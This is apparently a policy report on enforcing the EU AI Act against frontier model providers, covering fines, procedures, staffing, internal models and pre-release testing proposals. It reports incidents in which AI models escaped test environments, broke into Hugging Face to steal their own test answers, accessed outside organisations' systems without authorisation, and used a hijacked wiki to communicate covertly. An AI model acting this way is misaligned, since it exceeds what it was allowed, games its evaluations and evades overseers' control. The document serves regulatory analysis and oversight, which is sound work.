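The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million.

The Commission has to find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it can fine a provider for:

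- breaching the Act's rules for general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to carry out a measure under Article 93
- refusing access for an evaluation

A refusal can therefore be costly even if the model turns out to be harmless. When setting the fine, the Commission considers the gravity and duration of the breach and must take account of the provider's commitments, including those in the Code of Practice.

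Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond and can ask for more time. Its response can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can also see the documents that the findings rely on, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file with nothing blacked out, provided they don't pass the contents on to the provider.

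The provider has no right to see the file before it receives the preliminary findings. This keeps test questions secret, but a mistake in the test set-up may go unnoticed for months. A developer would immediately recognise an error like the low text limit behind DeepSeek-R1's low index score. The Office would be wise to discuss surprising results with the provider early, although no rule requires this.

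The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A case from alert to settlement

The company from the earlier examples released its model on 1 July 2027, after adding filters because the model had broken into a practice network in 46 of 100 attempts. The events below are invented but follow the legal steps.

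| Date | What happens | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2027 | The panel warns that ordinary customers are getting past the filters | At least 31 votes |
| 13 September | The Office demands the company's test records within three weeks | The Board informed; a stated purpose and deadline |
| 11 October | The Commission orders access to the weights within two weeks | The Board consulted; a decision that specifies the access |
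| 10 December | The Office's testers succeed in 70 of 100 attempts | Nothing further |
| 17 January 2028 | The company offers to block all hacking tasks for ordinary customers until it has better filters | Nothing; the dialogue is optional |
| 14 February | The Commission makes the offer binding | A formal decision |

The case takes more than five months even though nobody goes to court, and the model stays on sale throughout. The Commission could act faster by ordering interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. Its implementing regulation allows such measures only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find prima facie, meaning on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the provider has broken the rules.

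The legal basis for interim measures may be open to challenge. Articles 90 to 93 and 101 don't mention them, and an implementing regulation is only supposed to fill in the details of powers the Act already grants. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. If an interim order blocked an important launch, the provider would have a strong reason to contest it in court.

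### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026. It sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies, but Euractiv reports that questions about safety went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out others because it had already been in close contact with them. The safety questions covered how developers protect a model against theft by people or AI, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

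In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to their own test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers quoted in the coverage disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

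The scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October and then contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* gives these details but doesn't mention a qualified alert, so the panel has evidently influenced a case without using its formal power. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

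By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluations, formal proceedings or fines. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December. News reports that the EU is already "investigating" the companies refer to the information requests. The Commission could be evaluating a model privately, because it can do so without opening proceedings and no rule requires it to announce an evaluation.

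### Staff, money and access

Estimates of the Office's safety staff range from 36 to more than 40. In July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most capable models at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told Parliament in June that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office, and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Soares's figure is 38. The sources may have counted on different dates or defined the unit differently, but the gap is too small to matter.

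The forty people in the AI Office's safety unit are enough for a few serious evaluations, but not for routine testing of every leading model. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI needs six people for four months. If the Office assigned as many to each case, the unit could handle six or seven cases at once, with nobody left to read Model Reports or incident reports. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups wrote to the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not seem to match its tasks.

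The Commission can hire outside help. In a 2025 call for tenders, it offered €9.08 million for technical support with AI safety, divided into six lots covering particular risks and the tools for testing them. The average of about €1.5 million a lot can pay for useful test sets, but it is far less than the cost of a single training run at the 10^25 threshold.

Recruitment has been slow too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted good researchers, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, but had not filled key leadership posts. Mätzler says the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

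Until August, access was as much of a problem as staffing. The Next Web reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos, which has unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but companies could then choose whom to give access to. Companies now risk a fine if they refuse a formal request from the Commission. That solves the legal problem, but the Office still needs people who know how to use the access.

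### The dispute over speed

Critics want the Commission to move faster. In July, think tanks, members of Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged the Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. Brando Benifei, who leads Parliament's work on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog. In November, the open letter to EU leaders that called for checks on providers' declarations also asked the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace of enforcement and its resources.

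The Commission answers that the law is strong enough and is already being enforced. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarises its argument that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or even bans. On 9 October, Virkkunen called the rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later in Dublin, she pointed to the information requests as proof that enforcement had begun.

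The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the Commission could have adequate powers on paper without using them. Most of the critics cited here want the Commission to use its existing powers in this area and don't ask for new ones.

AI companies release new models faster than the Commission completes its procedure. One of the models in the July incident was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra before the Commission finished assessing the company's answers. The Office would now learn little about the risks of OpenAI's newest model by evaluating Sol. Still, four months is not long for a regulator with a new law. The Commission has reason to collect its facts carefully, because the first cases raise a hard legal question about testing, and enforcement would be set back if the Court annulled a rushed decision.

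The strongest criticism is therefore that the Office has not evaluated a model, which matters more than the absence of fines. Fines punish past conduct and can wait a year or two, but a test is most useful while a model is new. The Office could run one without alleging a breach, because investigating systemic risk is sufficient grounds under Article 92. Even a modest evaluation of one current model would show whether the access rules work and whether the staff can apply them.

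### Why this is not approval before release

The Commission could use these powers together to stop a dangerous model, but they don't require an official test of every model. Each step is one the Commission "may" take, and the Act sets no deadline for the Office to examine a model.

Unlike a licensing authority, the Commission also has to show grounds for intervening, and it may not have the evidence in time. The company in the example doesn't have to send its Model Report until the day of the release, so the Commission could block the June launch only if it had already found signs of a breach by other means.

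The Commission would at least know the model was coming, because the company notified it in February. It could ask for test plans in March and early results in May. How far it could go beyond asking questions at that stage depends on whether its powers cover models not yet on the market, which is disputed. With about 40 people, the Office would in any case have to choose which launches to examine, and the others would go ahead without an official test.

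## Models tested or used inside a company before release

Until the summer of 2026, mainly specialists discussed whether the AI Act covers models that are not on the market. Then OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In the most serious case, a model that OpenAI had never released caused most of the damage.

### What happened in the tests

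OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's own account of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than in the versions its customers use. The models broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. The main model involved was a research model for internal use only, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

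In late May, an internal team saw a model reach the internet without permission, but the staff who handled a related security problem in July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Later tests showed that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

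Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the research model stopped.

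*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test.

Foo reported for Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about the July disclosures before making them public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI was less forthcoming about two earlier incidents. Its models infiltrated RubyGems, a platform for sharing software, in May, but OpenAI confirmed this only in September, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

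OpenAI did file a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had used for two months to message one another. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Whether OpenAI broke the Act's reporting rule in either case depends partly on whether the Act covered the models involved.

### The text on each side

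The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service there. Several passages are also relevant to models that have not yet been placed on the market or put into service.

| Passage | What it provides | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Excludes models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development | Companies |
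| Article 2(8) | Excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is on the market or in service, but not testing in real-world conditions | Companies |
| Article 3(63) | Leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before market release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | Companies |
| Recital 97 | Lifts the model duties for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" | Both |
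| Article 55 | Requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model | The Commission |

The companies' best argument comes from the Act's definitions. If a model in testing is not a "general-purpose AI model" under Article 3(63), it cannot be one with systemic risk, so Article 55 does not apply to it. The Act also defines a "provider" as a company that places its model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes this argument, and so do lawyers whom Constantin cites.

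However, Article 55 would make little sense if it covered nothing before release, because most risks from development arise then. The notification rules also apply before release, since a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the capability condition in Article 51. The law firm Quinn Emanuel writes that the duties begin as soon as a model meets that condition. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

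The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile for a model that a company plans to sell. The company will become the provider when it sells the model, so the Commission can expect it to manage the risks during training. The positions are much harder to reconcile for a model that is never sold, because its developer may never become its provider.

The testing exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, run to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. An accidental break-in to a stranger's servers doesn't fit that definition, but it may not be exempt either, because it is hard to describe as testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex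 that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. That seems the better reading, but no court has ruled on it.

In Recital 97, the sentence about models with systemic risk comes directly after the exception for internal processes, so it is most naturally read to mean that internal use does not exempt the most capable models from the obligations. A company could argue that the "relevant obligations" are only those that already apply under the articles, and that a recital can't create new ones. Both arguments have some merit, so the recital supports the Commission's case but does not settle it.

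### How legal researchers read the Act

The most detailed analysis is by Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research. Pistillo separates testing a model from internal deployment, which begins when a company makes the model available for use by its own staff. He finds four ways in which the Act could cover internal deployment:

- the company puts an AI system into service for its "own use in the Union"
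- it places the system on the EU market, even though the users are its own staff
- it uses the system as a "deployer" established or located in the EU
- people in the EU use the system's output

All four concern AI systems, but the duties to test and protect the most capable models apply to models. Recital 97 links the two by counting a company's own model as placed on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Apollo Research writes that this arguably includes internal systems. An in-house coding assistant would be an example.

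The case for applying the EU rules to internal use is weaker when nobody in the EU has access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have staff in Dublin, so an assistant available to all their engineers is in use in the EU. If a company gave access only to engineers in San Francisco, the Commission would have to rely mainly on the system's output, for instance by arguing that code the assistant wrote ended up in a product sold in Europe. That argument is much less direct and would be easier to contest.

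Pistillo then interprets the exemptions so that they are consistent with each other. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before internal deployment, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and deployed solely for scientific research. Any other model would come under the Act when staff start using it for their work. This is a sensible starting point for regulation, because a company normally gives a model more access and relies on it more when staff are using it than during closed testing. The July incident is an exception that complicates this reasoning.

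Kwon and Casper reach a similar conclusion in their January 2026 comparison of American and European laws. They think the Act's provisions suggest that it covers a system once a company puts it into service for its own use, and they consider the scientific exemption narrow. But they describe the boundaries as untested and point out problems that would remain even if a court agreed with them. Internal models can change continuously, and the company decides whether a change is "material" enough to require a new risk assessment. The detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, so for an internal model the AI Office would mostly have the company's general safety framework and reports of any serious incidents.

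*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), written after OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, concludes that the Act may cover models that companies never release, and that companies can't assume otherwise. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, since these often work only inside the developer's company.

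### Three cases

The readings agree more than the public argument suggests. They differ mainly over models that companies never intend to release.

| Case | Pistillo | Kwon and Casper | Andrš | Duties start only at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model in a closed test | Arguably outside | Not yet internal deployment, so probably outside | May be covered | Outside |
| An unreleased model doing research for the company | Covered, unless it is solely for scientific research | Probably covered, but untested | May be covered | Outside |
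| An internal version of a released model | Covered | Covered, but the company judges which changes matter | Not the subject of the article | Covered, if it counts as the same model |

Some of these entries apply a reading to a case that its author does not discuss in exactly this form.

OpenAI's research model was being tested when it attacked Hugging Face. Pistillo's reading would exempt the test itself, although the exemption might have ended when the model reached real systems. If so, OpenAI's duties would have begun only when the safeguards failed, too late for it to assess the risks in advance. The Commission would still have grounds to demand an incident report, but would find it harder to punish the company for a badly designed test.

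Suppose a developer keeps a model in-house, and 500 engineers in several countries use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Under Pistillo's approach this is internal deployment, so the company would have to rely on the exemption for scientific research, arguing that AI research is science. The Commission could answer that the company did not develop the model *solely* for research if staff also use it to review contracts or answer their questions. Recital 25 supports the Commission here, because it keeps AI systems that were not developed solely for research under the Act even when people use them to do research.

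A company could avoid that answer by training and using a model only for AI research. The Act's application would then depend on whether commercial research that leads to a product counts as "scientific", a term the Act does not define. This would be an odd loophole, since Recital 110 lists models training other models as a possible systemic risk.

The exemption may also be too narrow for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their models and code alongside their papers could be liable under the Act. A university group that publishes its models and code could therefore have duties that a company avoids by keeping a far more powerful research model secret, though the group's duties would usually be lighter.

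The Commission can most easily apply the duties to an internal version of a model that has already been released. Its guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a version without the usual safeguards would still count as the released model. Article 2(8) gives the company little help, because it exempts only activity before a model goes on the market. For example, if Opus 4.7 was on sale in the EU when Anthropic ran the tests, the duties applied.

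Covering internal models is useful because they can be riskier than the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change code or start training runs. Anthropic's models in the three incidents had their safety training, but not the filters and monitoring the company adds to public versions.

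The same-model rule could also matter in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says it developed its research model through reinforcement learning, a stage that comes after pre-training. If the research model came from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market, the Commission's guidelines would treat it as a version of that model, even though OpenAI never meant to release it. The two sides' argument about unreleased models would then matter little. The Commission can check by asking OpenAI which base model it used.

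### What the Commission has said

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, "such as the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic", in MLex's words, might count as placing it on the market. The Commission plans to assess each incident individually.

A general rule that testing a model places it on the market would go too far. Article 2(8) would then exempt almost nothing, and courts are reluctant to read a provision in a way that leaves it without effect. The argument is stronger for a model that staff rely on to run the business, such as one that handles customers' requests internally, because Recital 97 exempts internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others.

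Stanciuc summarises a Bloomberg report that offers a narrower theory. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Act exempts research, but the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This fits Article 55's reference to development, and would let the Commission examine how a company contains its models without treating every experiment as a product launch. The theory still requires a model that the Act covers, so the case would be strongest for models that the companies had released or were preparing to release, and weakest for the research model that did most of the damage.

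The duties already applied to new models when the incidents took place, between April and July 2026, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August. A company could therefore object to a fine for what it did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued afterwards, such as a missing report or inadequate containment that was still not fixed. The information requests it sent in the autumn also ask what the companies have changed since the incidents, which would help to establish whether any failures continued.

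OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that companies may not have to report future ones.

The Commission says publicly that the law is sufficient. When journalists asked in September about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, a spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That reply describes the Commission's powers over models on the market more accurately than its powers over models being tested before release.

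### Whether to amend the Act

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who negotiated the Act, told MLex that the Commission should explain its reading of the testing exemption as soon as possible. He said judging incidents case by case "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act should be able to deal with the most capable models, but says it would need an update if the exemption covers models that escape from tests.

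Brando Benifei, who also negotiated the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the legal powers and mainly needs political backing, money and expertise. He wants clearer rules that discourage irresponsible behaviour by companies, but not a ban on research. The powers he listed include restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", so it is unclear whether they cover unreleased models.

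Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, considers the Act inadequate for the most capable models. He told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict a model's availability in Europe and that its strongest power is to impose fines. Under Article 93, the Commission can only request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall its model, though a provider that refuses risks a fine. Those measures would achieve very little for a model with no customers, so his doubt is reasonable in this case.

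In Soares's article, Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the underlying reason is that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market or into service. Such laws work well for toys and lifts, which rarely harm the public while still in the factory. Lagodinsky similarly says that the risk from AI comes with "technological availability", not with public release.

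The Commission could start by revising its guidelines to specify when internal use counts as placing a model on the market, and whether a model that escapes from a test is still exempt. This would be quick, but the guidelines don't bind the courts and can't remove an exemption in the Act. A delegated act probably couldn't remove one either, because the scope of a law is one of its essential elements.

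A fairly short amendment could apply the duties on risk assessment, security and incident reporting to any model above the compute threshold that a company trains or uses in the EU, whether or not it plans a release. Ordinary research would be largely unaffected, since few university groups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because the largest American developers train and test most of their models outside the EU. A rule for a model in California that nobody in Europe uses would be difficult to justify and enforce. Lawmakers could instead make compliance with the duties a condition of selling other models in the EU.

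Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are more modest examples. Both require quarterly summaries of internal use, according to Kwon and Casper. These summaries would not have stopped the July incident, which developed over weeks, but the regulator would at least learn from them that a powerful internal model exists. However, they too depend on what the company chooses to report.

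Another option is to make better use of the Code of Practice. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the commitments they made by signing it, including reassessing risks after serious incidents. He also wants regulators to say which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed a problem. That would be more useful than withdrawing a product because, as he points out, a company can shut one model down and switch to another.

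### If the strongest models stay inside

These gaps matter more if companies keep their strongest models for themselves. Kwon and Casper think competition gives companies strong reasons to do so, for work that is too valuable or too risky to open to outsiders. AI research is the clearest example. They note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

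Some delay between internal use and release is normal. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. If a company planned from the start to release a model, the Commission would know about it from the notification, and a Model Report would eventually follow. Neither step might apply to a model that stays internal permanently, because both depend on a planned release. A company that considered its model too dangerous to sell could therefore tell the AI Office less about it than about a safer one.

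Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks. Criminals without access can't use it to plan a cyberattack, and it can't manipulate millions of users. But thieves can still steal its weights, and the company can still lose control of it. The summer's incidents involved no customers.

Outsiders would also have fewer ways to notice a problem. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model generates none of the user complaints, independent research and press coverage that a released one does. They contrast this with American nuclear power stations, where inspectors work on site, and with new medicines, whose makers must submit their trial plans before testing starts. Outside researchers found the German wiki only because the agents had left thousands of posts on a public website.

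If a company uses its strongest internal model to write code and design experiments for the next one, a flaw in the internal model could also carry over into a model that Europeans later use. The Commission would have authority over that later model and could ask how the company developed it. By then, however, the internal model might have worked for months with access to the company's code and computers that no customer would get.

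## Proposals for official testing before release

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, for selected organisations only. No EU agency was among them. The Commission wanted to examine the model that spring but had no power to demand access. Most current proposals for official testing before release respond to that dispute or to the break-ins by AI models that became known in the summer.

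### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On 6 May, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had also just declined to meet members of Parliament and the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect in August.

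George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's side of the talks, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. The company also began contacting national governments.

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to travel to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic in person for access to its Mythos model. Days later, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, its programme for testing Mythos before a wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Pisonero Hernández wrote in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements.

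Then the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's most capable models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US later withdrew the restrictions. On 10 September, The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5. The agency already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to the same article.

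An EU agency first tested a model like Mythos about five months after Mythos launched, and the EU needed consent from both Anthropic and the US government. Since August the Commission has been able to order companies to give access, at least for models on the EU market, but it can't order the US government to lift an export ban. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the American restrictions a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

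A good record as a tester doesn't guarantee access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although that institute is one of the best-known state evaluators of AI.

It is less clear how much the delay harmed Europe. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the May hearing that companies were successfully fixing their own software with less sophisticated models. That is a good answer to the fear that Europe could not defend itself without Mythos, but it doesn't help a regulator that has to judge what Mythos can do.

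### What the Commission plans to build

The European Commission had faced pressure from national governments since the launch of Mythos, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*. It responded on 7 July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three of the plan's nine measures concern testing and access.

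| Measure | Purpose | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Test models for systemic risks, including cyberattacks, and check whether safeguards work | The Commission, through a call for applicants | 2027 |
| Blueprint for structured access | Guidance on how providers can give European organisations access to models with strong hacking abilities | The Commission with ENISA | End of 2026 |
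| Secure testing platform | Let public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure try out models for defensive work | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |

The Commission has not set a budget for any of the three. The plan mentions €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for defence technology companies, but neither sum is for testing models before release. Participants on the platform will use their own accounts with AI companies and pay their own costs.

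Only the evaluation capacity would do the kind of testing that a release could depend on. It would assess a model's dangerous abilities and the provider's safeguards, and warn of new risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and other fields. The Commission plans to create it because most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. The plan does not specify which organisation will run it or how many people it will employ.

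Hospital networks or power companies could use the platform to test whether a model is good at spotting flaws in their own software, inside simulated systems where a mistake does no damage. The European Commission states that the platform is not meant for checking models against the AI Act.

The blueprint deals most directly with the Mythos dispute. It will suggest who should get early access to a restricted model, from EU institutions to security firms and researchers, and what security they need. It will also set out what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government cuts off access. Separately, the Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states. The blueprint creates no new obligations for providers, so it would not have compelled Anthropic to cooperate in May.

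### Whether the planned testing is compulsory

Testing by the new EU body would be voluntary. The plan's introduction promises more European capacity to evaluate frontier AI "before it is released" to the market, but that would not oblige developers to submit their models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence* (2026) files the plan under "Testing requirement", but an action plan can't impose one. Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) described the plan as mostly recommendations.

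A footnote in the plan states that the evaluation capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body", the EU's term for an organisation that certifies products against legal requirements. A provider could use the capacity as one of the outside evaluators that the Code of Practice normally requires, or choose a different one. If it used the capacity, it would have to send the results to the AI Office with its Model Report, so officials would see them by about the time of release.

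The Commission wants the same body to help providers comply and to support the AI Office's supervision, which could create two problems. A company that can choose its evaluator may avoid one so close to the regulator, and an evaluator that needs customers may hesitate to upset them. Stable public funding would reduce the second problem, which is one reason the missing budget matters.

Under the plan, the Commission will also propose criteria for the outside evaluators that the Code requires, and these criteria could prove more important than the new body. If signatories could use only evaluators that met them, the result would be close to the register of vetted testers that Spain suggested in 2023, without an amendment to the Act. The plan leaves open how strict the criteria will be and whether anyone will check that evaluators meet them. The criteria would not bind companies that have not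 signed the Code.

### Other proposals since the summer

Hungary has made the most far-reaching proposal. Its informal discussion paper, published in October 2026, calls for a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the team could take part while companies were still developing and testing their models, assess the risks, and slow or stop development of a model it considered too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. He argued that companies' voluntary promises are not enough and that governments need to go beyond studies and declarations.

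The paper has no legal force, and a power to halt development would go well beyond anything in the Act. The main difficulty is that most of the leading companies train their models in the United States, where EU officials have no right to enter an office or stop a training run. The EU could make access a condition of selling models in Europe, but a company might then keep its most sensitive models off the European market. The proposal's main advantage is that it would cover models that are never released, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

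Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has relied more on persuasion. On 16 September she told Parliament that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). She also called for international cooperation on testing.

Her phrase echoed an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published four days earlier. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objected that much of this had been EU law since August 2025. Constantin is right about testing, security and incident reports. But Article 55 doesn't require outside evaluators or make a company wait for their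 verdict, so on those points Amodei wanted more than the Act requires.

On 22 September, von der Leyen joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories also wanted qualified outside experts to assess models, with enough access to do so. They suggested a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reached agreed levels of capability. The German, Spanish and Dutch leaders signed, but those of France, the US, China and the UK did not.

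The statement is a political commitment, and its central demand is ambiguous. If companies may do the mandatory testing themselves, the EU already has such a rule. If the outside experts must also complete their assessment before release, the EU would have to change the Act, and the Commission's president has in effect endorsed a stricter rule than the one in her own July plan.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. The testing promise adds little for OpenAI, Anthropic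 and Microsoft because they have signed the EU's Code, which already requires outside testing with two narrow exceptions.

The November open letter to EU leaders came from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, the three nonprofits that want the EU to verify providers' declarations. According to Uuk's summary, the letter asks for full use of the existing law and for EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed, but not for an approval system. Verification would still require many of the same people and tools as an approval system, because officials can't confirm a company's test results unless they can repeat the tests.

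There appears to be no formal proposal for a law on official testing before release. Virkkunen ruled out new legislation with the July plan, and Tanács was still asking for concrete measures in December. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is related, but the Commission presents it as a way to expand Europe's data centres and reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers. Its definition of frontier models is slightly broader than the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities because it includes models that only "approach" the state of the art.

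### Four ways to organise it

The EU could keep the present system, in which a provider notifies the Commission and releases the model when it likes. It could add a waiting period, during which official testers would have access to the finished model. It could require a report from an accredited testing body, or it could ban release until the Commission had approved the model.

The staff needed can be roughly estimated from Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which takes six people four months, or 24 person-months. Four teams of six, one for each of the four risks in the Code, would do the same amount of work in one month. If ten companies each released three major models a year, thorough testing would take 720 person-months a year, or 60 full-time testers. Fewer testers would be needed if they skipped models that were clearly no more capable than older ones.

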